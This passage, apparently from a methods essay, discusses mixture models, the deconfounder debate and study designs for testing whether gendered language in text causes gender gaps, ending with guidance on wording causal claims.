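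A mixture of regressions gives each group its own line:

y = a_k + b_k × x + error

Language might be related to women's seats in one group of countries and not in another, and a mixture model with a separate slope for each group could reveal this. But the simplest version assumes that a country's probability of being in each group doesn't depend on its bias score. In the example, high scores are much more common in the second group. Although both true slopes are zero, the simplest version would have to give at least one group a positive slope to account for the overall trend. A researcher can avoid this by letting the group probabilities depend on the bias score.

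### The Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process mixture can estimate the number of groups from the data, while a finite mixture requires someone to choose it. Statisticians often explain the process as customers entering a restaurant and sitting at tables. Here, each customer stands for a country and each table for a group.

The first customer sits at an empty table. Each later customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a number called the concentration, α. If n customers are already seated, then

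P(new table) = α / (n + α)

With α = 1, the second customer starts a new table with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on to the ninety-ninth, with probability 1/99. The first customer always starts a table, so the expected number of tables is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99, or about 5.2. The expected number of groups among 99 countries is therefore about five before the model is given any data.

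To fit the model, a program starts with some arrangement and removes one country from its table. It scores each occupied table by multiplying the number of countries there by how well the removed country fits them, and an empty table by multiplying α by how well the country would fit a typical new group. It then picks a table for the country at random, with higher-scoring tables more likely, and moves on to the next country. After thousands of rounds, the researcher can count how often any two countries shared a table. If the Philippines sat with Mexico in 60% of the rounds and with Thailand in 30%, the estimates of the slopes would reflect that uncertainty.

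The choice of α affects the answer, especially with so few countries. The table gives the model's prior expectations for 99 countries.

| Concentration | Expected number of groups | Chance that two given countries share a group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 5 | 15.7 | 17% |

With α = 1, the prior probability that all 99 countries are in a single group is only 1 in 99, so the prior favors more than one group. The model can also keep adding small groups that don't exist, even with a great deal of data.

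### Limits of the groups

The groups a mixture model finds depend on the shapes the researcher allows them to have. Income per person, for example, has many low values and a long tail of high ones, so a mixture of bell curves will usually need at least two groups to fit it, even if countries form a continuous range from poor to rich. If the researcher takes the logarithm of income first, the groups may merge, so separate "rich" and "poor" clusters may result from the choice of scale.

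Many of the groups will also be small. With α = 1, about three of the five groups are expected to contain ten countries or fewer. With ten countries, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.86. The main reason to use a mixture of regressions is to give each group its own slope, but 99 countries are enough to estimate only one or two of these slopes at all precisely. The model doesn't solve Galton's problem either, because its simplest version treats the countries within a group as independent.

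Even a correct grouping doesn't show why the groups differ. In the example with two groups, wealth might have raised both the bias score and the gap index in the second group. Or the countries in that group might all have changed how they wrote about women in the same decade, and this might have brought more women into politics. The same mixture model would fit both histories equally well. In the second history, language would have caused the whole difference between the groups, but there would still be no correlation within them, so a researcher who controlled for group would wrongly conclude that language had no effect.

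### Substitutes for unmeasured confounders

The strongest claim for these models is that a hidden group can stand in for confounders that nobody measured. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposes a method based on this idea, called the deconfounder. In its example, a producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because it affects both the casting and the revenue. But genre also makes certain actors appear together, so the cast lists contain evidence about genre even if nobody recorded it.

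The deconfounder needs several possible causes. For countries, these could be the scores for the nine themes in Friedman and colleagues' country table. The method would then have three steps:

1. Fit a model with a hidden variable, such as a mixture model, that makes the themes unrelated to one another inside each group.
2. Estimate each country's group from its theme scores.
3. Control for the group while estimating how the themes affect the gender gap.

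A researcher can test the first step by hiding some theme scores and checking whether the model predicts them. Wang and Blei therefore described the method as replacing an uncheckable search for confounders with a checkable model. They still had to assume that no unmeasured confounder affects only one of the causes.

That assumption may not hold for countries. National wealth might affect many themes at once, but a law that reserves parliamentary seats for women could affect words about government and the number of seats women hold without affecting words about illness or childcare. Such a law would not show up in the correlations between themes, so the deconfounder would not adjust for it.

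Critics made the more basic objection that the method can fail even without such confounders. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples. In the first, all relations are linear, and the same data fit effects ranging from the wrong sign to nearly double the true size. Adding more causes doesn't necessarily narrow this range.

The second counterexample has two hidden groups, which makes it closer to a mixture model of countries. The data can reveal how large the groups are and how each cause behaves in them, but not the effect on the outcome. Suppose half of all countries belong to hidden group H. Among countries with one combination of theme scores, 20% belong to H and 50% have a small gender gap. The data don't show how many of that 20% have small gaps. If none do, giving every country that combination of scores would produce a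 small gap in 31% of countries. If all do, the figure would be 69%. D'Amour proved that the effect can't be determined without further assumptions about how the outcome depends on the causes and the hidden variable, unless there is no confounding.

Measuring enough themes to identify each country's group exactly would not solve this problem. Every country with a given combination of scores would then belong to the same group, so we could not compare how countries from the two groups fare with the same scores. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), by Imai and Jiang, makes the same criticism and notes that the assumptions needed to avoid it may severely limit where the method applies.

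Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, objected that no fact about observed data can show that a researcher has removed confounding, because data never include what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), they gave a short numerical example. Translated to countries, it involves two themes and a hidden fact about each country, which is whether it would have a small gap under some fixed kind of language. These four combinations are equally common:

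| First theme | Second theme | Would have a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Male | No |
| Male | Female | Yes |
| Female | Male | Yes |
| Female | Female | No |

The two themes are unrelated, so a model of the themes shows no sign of a confounder. Neither theme by itself is related to the hidden fact, but the two together determine it completely. A researcher who compared the combinations would therefore mistake pre-existing differences for effects of language.

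In a 2019 reply, Wang and Blei denied that the method had "foundational errors". They acknowledged that it reduces bias but makes estimates less precise, and advised against using it when the causes affect one another. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), they repeated that the method is "not a turnkey solution", restated their assumptions, and argued that the counterexamples violate them. For instance, the theory requires the causes to pin down a hidden variable, and the causes in the table don't.

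In an update to their counterexamples, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the restated assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but argued that the original theorems then fail because some comparisons become meaningless. If the causes determine the group exactly, asking what happens to countries with the same causes in a different group is like asking about a number that equals 1 and has a square of 10.

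I find the critics more convincing about what the method can do in general, but the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ogburn and colleagues accept that such methods can work when the confounder is a group label and the causes have the same effect in every group. Countries in cultural clusters are close to this case. But a researcher who assumes equal effects can't estimate a separate slope for each cluster, which was the appeal of a mixture of regressions.

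The Twitter data would be a poor candidate even then. The theory relies on many causes, and the country table has only nine themes. The themes may also affect one another, since people who write more about crime will probably write more about danger. The hidden variable might be who tweets in English in each country, which shifts many scores at once.

Later work has tried to avoid the overlap problem by observing each case more than once. *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that some hidden confounders differ between cases but stay fixed over time, and that others change over time but are the same for every case. Estimating both requires many cases and many points in time, whereas Friedman and colleagues have only one bias score per theme for each country.

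## Study designs that can isolate a cause

A single set of bias scores for each country cannot show what would have happened if people had written differently, whatever statistical model is used. Other researchers have come closer by following language and outcomes over time, studying courts that assign judges roughly at random, showing people different search results, and changing only the name on a job application. These designs rule out explanations that the country correlations cannot, but most of them answer a narrower question.

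### Which changed first

A cause must come before its effect, so one test is whether language changed before or after women's position did. Long historical series are of limited help with this. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Garg and colleagues found that a given bias score corresponded to about the same share of women in an occupation in every decade. This makes old text a useful record of women's work, but it doesn't show which changed first. If women's share rose steadily, the relation would look the same in every decade whether language was ten years behind or ten years ahead.

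Two unrelated series can also correlate strongly if both follow steady trends. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021) found that occupation words in US court opinions leaned toward men in every five-year span before 1980, and that this bias has hovered around zero since. The decline in bias correlated strongly with the rise in women's employment. But a century contains only 20 such spans, and over 20 spans two unrelated series will correlate at about −0.9 if one rises by a unit per span, the other falls by a unit, and both also vary randomly with a standard deviation of two units. A better test would be whether language changed most during or just after the spans in which women's employment rose fastest.

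For *School, Studying, and Smarts*, Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023) chose a period when women caught up with men in education and then overtook them. They trained embeddings on 200 million words of American print from 1930 to 2009. Morikawa's (森川, 2025) Japanese review of the study, *学校，勉強，知性*, gives approximate dates for these changes.

| Words about | Around 1940 | Later |
|---|---|---|
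| School | Neutral | Feminine by 1955 |
| Studying | Neutral | Feminine by 1975 |
| Intelligence | Slightly feminine | More masculine from 1955, clearly masculine from 1990 |
| Lack of intelligence | Feminine | Masculine by about 1990 |
| Cooperative behaviour | Feminine | No change |
| Disruptive behaviour | Masculine | No change |

Whether the language changed before the gender gap appeared depends on which outcome is measured. American women first earned more than half of bachelor's degrees in the early 1980s, about 25 years after words about school had become feminine. But girls had outnumbered boys among high-school graduates since the nineteenth century, long before the language changed.

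The dates are also imprecise. Each embedding covers 20 years of text, and the next one starts five years later, so neighbouring embeddings share three quarters of their years. If "1955" is the middle of a window, the window covers 1945 to 1964. A lag of less than a decade would be hard to detect.

The study by Boutyline and colleagues is more informative about what happens to stereotypes when a gap closes. As studying became more strongly associated with women, intelligence became more strongly associated with men, and the two trends were almost mirror images. Boutyline and colleagues argue that people came to attribute women's success to effort and men's to talent, which preserved men's higher status. But *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* reports that English-language books came to associate men less with careers and science, and women less with family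 and the arts. So a stereotype can weaken or strengthen as a gap narrows, depending on which words are studied.

Even if one change clearly came before another, that wouldn't show that the first caused the second. If a party nominates more women, newspapers will write about them before any of them win seats, but the nominations cause both the coverage and the wins.

### Testing both directions in companies

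Companies make it easier to study timing, because there are hundreds of them and they publish documents every year. Lawson, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Hiring women into senior leadership positions is associated with a reduction in gender stereotypes*, used annual reports, shareholder documents and calls with investors from large US companies. They measured how close female words lay to words for agency, such as "independent" and "confident". For 328 companies, they then estimated two equations together. In simplified form:

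language now = a × earlier language + b × earlier share of women on the board + the company's usual level + error

share of women now = c × earlier share of women + d × earlier language + the company's usual level + error

If b is above zero, women's share of the board predicts later language beyond what earlier language predicts. If d is above zero, language predicts later appointments. Lawson and colleagues found both. A one-standard-deviation increase in women's share of the board, roughly one extra woman, was associated with a rise of 0.31 standard deviations in the language score over the next seven periods. A one-standard-deviation increase in the language score was associated with a rise of one percentage point in women's share of the board.

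Lawson and colleagues call the second effect much smaller, but the two figures are in different units. On a board of ten, one extra woman is ten percentage points, so one point is about a tenth of a standard deviation. By this estimate, the effect of women on language is about three times the effect of language on women. The statistical evidence is slightly stronger for the smaller effect (p = 0.007) than for the larger one (p = 0.039).

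Because the equations include each company's usual level, lasting differences between companies can't explain the results. Changes within a company still could. For instance, pressure from investors might alter a company's reports one year and its board the next. The timing is also imprecise, because each language score pools three years of documents and neighbouring scores share two of those years, so "earlier" and "now" overlap.

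Lawson and colleagues also compared 11 companies that replaced a male chief executive with a woman and 22 similar companies that didn't. The link between female words and agency words grew stronger in 8 of the 11 companies that hired a woman and 6 of the 22 others. Chance would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. The paper reports much stronger evidence, a t-statistic of 490, but only by counting 27,000 reanalyses of the same 33 companies as separate observations. For positive agency words, about two thirds of the difference between the groups came from the link weakening in the comparison companies, and only a third from it strengthening in those that hired a woman.

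Lawson and colleagues say they can't settle the causal question, because nobody assigns chief executives at random. The results are also hard to generalize beyond companies. A company has reasons to praise its new chief executive to investors, so its annual report may change even if the way the public writes about women doesn't.

Close elections would offer a cleaner test of whether outcomes change language. Lonati and colleagues recommend regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below a cutoff. A researcher could compare districts where a woman narrowly beat a man with districts where a woman narrowly lost to a man. Luck largely decides such elections, so a later difference in local language would probably be an effect of the woman's victory. The design could not test whether language affects who wins.

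### Judges assigned by chance

Within a given court and year, US appeals courts assign cases to three-judge panels almost at random. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) uses this near-random assignment to test whether judges who write in more stereotyped ways treat women differently.

For each of 139 judges with at least 1.5 million words of written opinions, they trained a separate embedding on those opinions. In each embedding, they drew one line from female to male words and another from family to career words. The cosine between the two lines is the judge's "gender slant". It is near 1 if the judge's writing strongly associates men with careers and women with families, and 0 if there is no such association. The average was 0.19. The table shows how outcomes differed when a judge's slant was one standard deviation higher.

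| Outcome | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against expanding women's rights in gender-related cases | 4.1 points more | 61% |
| Votes to reverse a lower-court decision by a woman, relative to one by a man | 1.0 point more | 15.7% for women, 18.0% for men |
| Senior judge assigns the court's opinion to a woman | 1.7 points less | 38% |

Suppose Judge A votes to reverse 25% of decisions and Judge B 15%, and each case is randomly assigned to one of them. Their cases are then alike on average, so the 10-point difference is the effect of drawing Judge A rather than Judge B. Judge A's slant may not be the cause, because Judge A may also be older and more conservative, and random assignment doesn't separate the effects of these traits.

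Ash and colleagues had to use controls to get closer to the effect of slant, as a study of countries would. They adjusted for the judges' sex, age group, religion, law school and the party of the president who appointed them, among other things. These adjustments did not change the result for votes on women's rights. Unmeasured differences between judges would have to matter twice as much as the measured ones to explain that result away. The reversal result is less secure, because without controls for judges' traits the estimate was 0.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

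Low-slant judges reversed women's decisions less often than men's, while high-slant judges reversed both at similar rates. If women's decisions deserve fewer reversals, high-slant judges are too hard on women. If women's and men's decisions are equally good, low-slant judges are too hard on men or too easy on women. Ash and colleagues have no independent measure of decision quality, so they can't tell which interpretation is right.

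The slant score in this study measures attitudes. Nothing in the results suggests that the wording itself affects a judge's votes. A clerk who changed "he" to "he or she" throughout a judge's opinions might lower the judge's slant score, but the judge would presumably vote as before.

To isolate the effect of slant on judges' votes, a study would need an instrumental variable, which is something random that changes slant and affects votes in no other way. Having a daughter comes close, since it is random among judges with the same number of children. In that comparison, judges with daughters had about half a standard deviation less slant, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on 98 judges. Daughters still can't isolate the effect of slant, because having one may change how a judge votes without changing how the judge writes.

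Ash and colleagues roughly estimated how the reversals affect women's careers. Lower-court judges whose decisions are often reversed are less likely to be promoted to an appeals court. If a woman's appealed cases went to judges with one standard deviation more slant than average, her chance of promotion would be 6.3% lower in relative terms than that of a man in the same position, falling from a baseline of 6.8% to about 6.4%.

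Even this small estimate may overstate the effect for most women. It assumes that reversals themselves reduce judges' chances of promotion, which random assignment doesn't test. And a woman whose rulings are often appealed will usually get a mix of high-slant and low-slant judges, unless her whole appeals court leans one way. Women hold about 30% of US judgeships, and a change of less than half a percentage point in the chance of promotion can explain very little of the gender gap.

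### Experiments with search results

In an experiment, the researcher decides what people see. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) reports another cross-country correlation, in which an image search for "person" returned more men in countries with wider gender gaps. It then tests whether such results could influence people.

In the first experiment, 130 Americans saw image results for four jobs that few people know: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker, or wigmaker. The pictures for each job were randomly set to show either 90% men, as in the most male-dominated national results, or equal numbers of women and men. Beforehand, most participants guessed that a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, they said a woman was more likely 58% of the time for jobs with balanced pictures and 31% of the time for jobs with mostly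 male ones. When choosing between a female and a male applicant, they were also more likely to pick the woman if the job's pictures were balanced. In two further experiments, with 265 people, pictures showing 70% women shifted judgements toward women.

Because participants were assigned at random, their wealth, religion and other traits can't explain the difference. It could still arise if participants guessed the purpose of the experiments and answered accordingly, which is a risk when the same question comes before and after the pictures.

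The change in beliefs is partly sensible. If nine out of ten perukers in the pictures are men, someone who doesn't know the trade should guess that a peruker is a man. The hiring choice is more worrying, because the pictures contained no information about which applicant was better. But the choice was hypothetical, participants made it minutes after seeing the pictures, and they knew nothing else about the job. Pictures would probably have less influence on beliefs about nurses or engineers, which rest on years of experience.

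What people see online can also bias their beliefs about familiar jobs. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had people search Google for ordinary occupations. Those who looked for images came away with more gender-biased beliefs than those who looked for written descriptions. The country studies measure bias in text, so experiments with images may overstate its influence.

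In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation in Cross-National Political Google Searches*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) measured how skewed real search results are, which most experiments do not do. They searched for images of people in the parliaments of 56 countries. Women made up 29.2% of the people pictured for lower or single chambers, slightly more than their 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. Women's share of the images was lower than their share of seats in 20 of the 84 chambers and higher in 21. For the US Senate, it was 5.8 percentage points lower.

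The researchers then showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a mock page of results for their own lower house. The page showed either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. The male-dominated page lowered people's estimates of women's share of seats by about 11 points compared with the balanced page. A second experiment with 781 Americans gave nearly the same figure.

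So a change of 40 points in the pictures moved estimates by 11 points. If the effect is proportional, the real shortfall for the Senate would lower estimates by about 1.6 points. Search results with equal numbers of women and men would change beliefs more than results with the true share would, so the size of "the effect of biased search results" depends on which alternative a researcher compares them with.

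Changing people's beliefs about who sits in parliament also may not change how they vote. Rohrbach and colleagues estimated that, by changing those beliefs, the male-dominated page lowered people's ratings of women's chances of winning by 0.17 on a scale from −5 to +5. This estimate is weaker evidence than the rest of the result, because the study randomly assigned which page people saw but not what they came to believe. People who think parliament has few women may also be more pessimistic about women's chances for other reasons. Vlasceanu and Amodio's claim that beliefs about a job led to the hiring choices has the same limitation.

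### Changing the language

Experiments that vary wording are closer to what an embedding measures. Cimpian and Markman told some children that girls are good at an unfamiliar skill, and told others about one girl who was good at it. The first group was more likely to see it as a girls' skill. A small change of wording can therefore teach a stereotype, at least about something a child has never met before. Lawson and colleagues cite research which found that gendered wording in job advertisements makes women less likely to apply for high-status positions.

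Lewis and Lupyan proposed testing bilingual people. Suppose text in one language associates men with careers more strongly than text in another. A person who speaks both could take the IAT in each. The person's income, religion and country would be the same both times, so none of them could explain a difference in the scores.

Nobody seems to have published this test for careers and gender using associations measured in text from both languages. *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality* (Pérez and Tavits, 2019) reports a related experiment in Estonia. The researchers randomly assigned bilingual people to answer a survey in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, or in Russian, which does. Those who answered in Estonian expressed more support for gender equality.

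That is an effect of the interview language, but its grammar may not be the cause. Being interviewed in Russian may also remind people of Russian-speaking relatives and television, and of what those relatives would think of their answers. The bilingual IAT would have the same problem. Using a language for half an hour is also different from growing up with it, so neither test could show how much a country's attitudes would change if its language changed.

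### From a name to a job

A language model that screens job applicants could contribute to a gender gap through a chain of three effects. The applicant's name has to change the model's recommendation, the recommendation has to change a recruiter's decision, and recruiters' decisions have to add up to a difference between women and men in the whole population.

| Link | A test that isolates it | Evidence so far |
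|---|---|---|
| Name to model output | Submit the same CV under different names | Shown, but the direction varies |
| Model output to human decision | Randomise the recommendations people receive | Shown for race in simulated hiring |
| Human decisions to a population gap | Randomise which employers use a model and follow jobs and pay | Not shown |

The effect of a name on a model is unusually easy to test. A researcher can give the model the same CV twice and change only "John" to "Mary". The main assumption is that the names differ only in gender. But a name may also suggest race, age or social class, so careful studies use many names.

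In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this with embedding models that rank CVs against job descriptions. Across nine occupations, the models significantly favoured female names in only 11% of tests. These models resemble the search engine that Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined in 2016, which ranked John's web page above Mary's.

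Chatbots have shown the opposite pattern. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked several of them to score about 361,000 randomised CVs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that such differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and a developer can change a model's behaviour in a single round of training. An audit therefore isolates the effect of a name on one model, and the result may not apply to later models.

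To test whether people follow a biased model when hiring, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) to choose between applicants for 16 occupations, with help from a simulated AI. With no AI, or an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some could still be influenced by the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

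The experiment isolates the effect of the recommendations, because the researchers set the bias themselves. But it was about race, and people may be more or less alert to bias against women. The participants also weren't filling real jobs, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring experiments provide some evidence about gender, though their participants saw pictures of other workers rather than recommendations about the applicants.

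An effect can shrink at each link in a causal chain. Suppose a model recommends women 4 percentage points less often than equally qualified men, recruiters follow it half the time and otherwise ignore it, and 30% of applications go through such a model. Women's chance of reaching the shortlist then falls by 4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6 points. The effect on employment could be smaller still, because some of the women will find work elsewhere. But it could be larger if most employers in an industry use the same model, which may reject the same women repeatedly, whereas the prejudices of separate recruiters would partly cancel out.

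### From an experiment to a country

The experiments show that skewed information can change judgements, but none of them measures a change in a national gender gap. Effects could be larger outside the laboratory, because people encounter stereotypes every day for decades, while an experiment may last ten minutes. But people also meet women who contradict the stereotypes, and the effect of a single exposure may fade by the next morning, so the effects could also be smaller.

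Lonati and colleagues point out that the source of a belief may matter too. A belief learned from a parent may affect a girl's choice of career more than the same belief picked up from search results, so an experiment with search results can't show the effect of a whole culture. Nobody loses anything when a participant in an experiment chooses a woman for an imaginary job. But in a parliament with a fixed number of seats, every additional woman takes a seat someone else would have had, and parties and voters may react.

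A more direct approach would be to randomise places. For example, an education ministry could introduce less stereotyped textbooks in randomly chosen school districts and see which subjects girls and boys later study. This trial would include effects that spread between pupils in a district, which an experiment on separate individuals misses. But it would need many districts. With 50 receiving the new books and 50 keeping the old ones, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 between-district standard deviations, which is far more than a textbook is likely to achieve. With 1,000 districts in total, the detectable difference would be about 0.18. Effects on pay would take decades to appear, and pupils would read many other texts in that time.

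## How to word claims of different strength

A trial that gave new textbooks to randomly chosen school districts could support the sentence "The new books changed which subjects girls study." A correlation across 99 countries can support only weaker claims. The table lists five common wordings and what a researcher needs before using each. X stands for gendered language, as measured by a bias score, and Y for a gender gap.

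| Wording | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| X is correlated with Y in this sample | The coefficient, its interval, and the number of other correlations tried |
| X predicts Y in new cases | Good guesses for places or years that played no part in choosing the words or fitting the line |
| X remains associated with Y after adjusting for Z | A regression that includes Z, and a reason for choosing Z |
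| The result is consistent with an effect of X on Y | A result that could have counted against the effect, and a list of other explanations that fit |
| Changing X changes Y | Random assignment of X or something close to it, or an observational estimate with assumptions the researcher can defend |

Friedman and colleagues' evidence supports saying that gender bias in government words "is correlated with" women's political power. It doesn't support a stronger claim, because they didn't test their scores on new countries, report adjusted correlations, or run an experiment that changed a country's language.

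Claims about prediction and claims about adjustment differ in kind, not only in strength. The number of open umbrellas on a street predicts how many drivers have their wipers on, tomorrow as well as today, but adjusting for rain removes the link. A claim about adjustment should also name the measure used rather than the concept it represents. "After adjusting for GDP per person" is accurate, while "after adjusting for development" is too broad because GDP doesn't capture all of development.

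"Consistent with" is the easiest of these wordings to misuse, because a correlation is usually consistent with several explanations. Friedman and colleagues wrote that the link between threat words and women's pay is consistent with men asserting dominance when they feel threatened. The link is also consistent with low pay leaving women more exposed to danger.

The phrase "consistent with" is more informative when the data could have contradicted the idea. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, began with one theory that economic development weakens traditional gender roles and others that imply stronger stereotypes in rich countries, so a correlation in either direction would have been consistent with at least one of them. Lewis and Lupyan, however, preregistered their prediction about British and American English, so the opposite result would have counted against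 it.

### Two meanings of "predict"

In statistics, a "predicted" value is often the point on a fitted line for a country already in the data, but a prediction in ordinary English is about something the forecaster doesn't know yet.

A score can have a statistically significant correlation with an outcome in one set of countries and still fail to predict that outcome in others. Suppose a researcher tries 20 scores that have nothing to do with women's seats in 99 countries, and keeps the one that correlates most strongly with seats. Its correlation will typically be about 0.21, positive or negative, which is enough to pass the 5% test. In a new set of countries, the correlation would be zero on average.

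When Friedman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that biases in language can "predict" gender gaps, they used the word in its statistical sense, since they calculated each correlation on the full set of countries. Their 2020 study covered 143 countries, at least 44 of them new, but they selected words again for each pairing of a theme with a statistic. To test prediction in the ordinary sense, they could have kept the words and fitted lines from 2019, used them to estimate women's share of seats in the new countries, and checked the estimates.

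An even better test would leave out a whole region. Neighbouring countries resemble one another, so Uruguay's figures are easier to predict when the line has been fitted to data that include Argentina's. A researcher could choose the words and fit the line without any Latin American countries, then use it to predict their gaps.

Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020), in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, offer a way to tell whether a study is about prediction. Researchers who want good predictions usually care about overall accuracy and check it on cases they held back. They have little reason to dwell on any single variable. Friedman and colleagues interpreted each theme separately and never combined them into one forecast, which suggests they were more interested in explaining the gaps than in forecasting them.

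### Disclaimers and causal wording in the same study

Both Twitter papers end by stating that their analyses "do not describe causality", but their earlier wording varies in strength. In 2019, Friedman and colleagues claimed that some biases in language "are associated with gender gaps", which is what their data show. But they also called the results consistent with a theory that differences in how a culture values the sexes "manifest in different gender opportunities and status", which gives the link a direction. The matching sentence in the 2020 paper uses "are associated with" instead, which is a small improvement. The 2020 paper also expresses the hope of informing policy, and suggests that the scores can help capture variables that "may cause structural barriers for women".

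A less obvious problem is the use of verbs of change. Friedman and colleagues described their main result as consistent with women's power increasing "as political language shows a more female bias". That sounds like something that happens over time, but the tweets all come from one year. The researchers compared countries with one another and didn't watch any country change. A sentence that matches the evidence would be:

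> Across 99 countries in 2018, women held more political power relative to men where government words in English-language tweets lay closer to female words (r = 0.53).

Lewis and Lupyan were careful in most of their 2020 paper. They wrote that their approach couldn't distinguish between language shaping stereotypes, language reflecting them, and some third factor influencing both. Near the end, though, they wrote that the correlation of −0.55 between career stereotypes in subtitles and women's share of STEM graduates "provides compelling evidence that language associations are related to real-world consequences". Strictly, "related to" makes no causal claim. But "consequences" does, because something is a consequence only if something else caused it. The sentence also leaves out the much weaker result from Wikipedia. A version at the right strength would be:

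> Across 18 languages, women made up a smaller share of STEM graduates where film and television subtitles associated men more strongly with careers (r = −0.55, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.11). Across 22 languages, the correlation for Wikipedia was −0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The wording became stronger when the university publicised the study. The headline of Kish (2020), *Language May Undermine Women in Science and Tech*, includes "may", but the first paragraph refers to stereotypes in language "that undermine efforts to support equality" in STEM careers. Lupyan acknowledged to Kish that the study had found only correlations, but argued that they held up when the researchers controlled for other factors, and that this "does suggest a causal influence".

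Which alternative explanations an adjusted correlation rules out depends on the controls. Lewis and Lupyan adjusted people's reaction-time scores for age, sex and the order of the tasks. These adjustments can't show whether attitudes shape language. They also don't remove differences in national wealth, and in Lewis and Lupyan's data, the languages of countries with higher GDP had stronger career stereotypes (r = 0.58). "The relationship persists after adjusting for participants' age and sex" would have been accurate.

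Lewis also suggested to Kish that authors and designers should keep gender-biased statistics out of children's books. If the aim is to weaken children's stereotypes, the advice assumes that the books affect those stereotypes. Someone could support it without that assumption, because unbiased books cost little more to produce or because they are fairer to girls whatever their effect. Lewis added that the question needs experiments and studies over time.

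Napp's case differs because it involves two causal questions: what makes stereotypes stronger in some countries, and what stereotypes then do. On the first question, Napp states that the analysis "cannot make any claim about causality", but also writes that the "impact" of individualism on stereotypes seems stronger than the impact of income. Napp explains in the same sentence that only individualism remained significant when both were in the regression, and that explanation is accurate without the word "impact".

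On the second question, Napp writes that stronger stereotypes "should lead to greater gender imbalances" whatever their origin, and recommends trying to reduce them. For example, longer parental leave could backfire in a country with strong stereotypes, because mothers might take more of it than fathers. The claim about stereotypes may well be right, but it relies on other research about their effects. The correlations with income and individualism provide no evidence for it.

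### The argument over causal words

Some journals try to prevent such problems by restricting causal language. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the medical journal JAMA allows it only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it for observational studies. Caution is reasonable because a reader who sees "biased language reduces women's share of seats" may assume that somebody has tested this. It is also easier for an editor to apply a simple rule than to judge whether a study's assumptions are plausible.

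Grosz and colleagues think such rules do more harm than good in psychology. They argue that researchers keep asking causal questions but stop saying so, which leaves their assumptions unstated. One of their examples is a well-known study that followed 1,000 children to age 32. Its title says that childhood self-control "predicts" health, wealth and public safety. But the researchers adjusted for intelligence and social class to isolate self-control, and concluded that it was a clear target for intervention, which makes sense only if self-control affects those outcomes.

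Vague wording also protects a study from criticism. Suppose one researcher reports that biased language "predicts" women's share of seats and recommends changing the language. A second researcher objects that wealth could explain the link. The first can answer that the finding was only descriptive. Grosz and colleagues compare this to a motte and bailey, a medieval castle where people lived in a pleasant courtyard and retreated to a fortified mound when attacked. The causal reading is the courtyard, because it makes the study interesting, and the descriptive reading is the mound the researcher retreats to when challenged.

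Some epidemiologists similarly argue that a medical study with an openly causal aim will have a clearer question and fewer errors in its analysis. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, point out that cost, ethics and the length of follow-up rule out many trials, and that carefully designed observational analyses can then provide evidence about effects.

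Restrictions on causal words can also lead writers to imply causation with other words. Of the 66 articles in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, 59 used the term "risk factor". Some applied it to known causes of a disease, such as sugar for tooth decay, or treated risk factors as targets for intervention.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Grosz and colleagues want researchers to state the causal question and the assumptions behind an answer, which is different from announcing a cause. A study of countries could follow their advice like this:

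> We want to know whether political language affects women's share of seats. Our estimate would equal that effect if income, schooling and region were the only common causes, if we had measured them accurately, and if women's share of seats did not affect political language. We doubt the last assumption.

This uses causal words without claiming that language has an effect, and it gives critics something definite to dispute. A cautious editor could accept it, as long as the conclusion keeps the conditions.

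### How readers take hedged claims

Cautious verbs are a weak safeguard because readers do not always take them literally. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 articles on non-randomised studies from 18 leading health journals. In each abstract, reviewers found the main sentence linking a possible cause to an outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation.

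| Implied causation | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Weak | 34.2% |
| Moderate | 33.2% |
| Strong | 18.7% |

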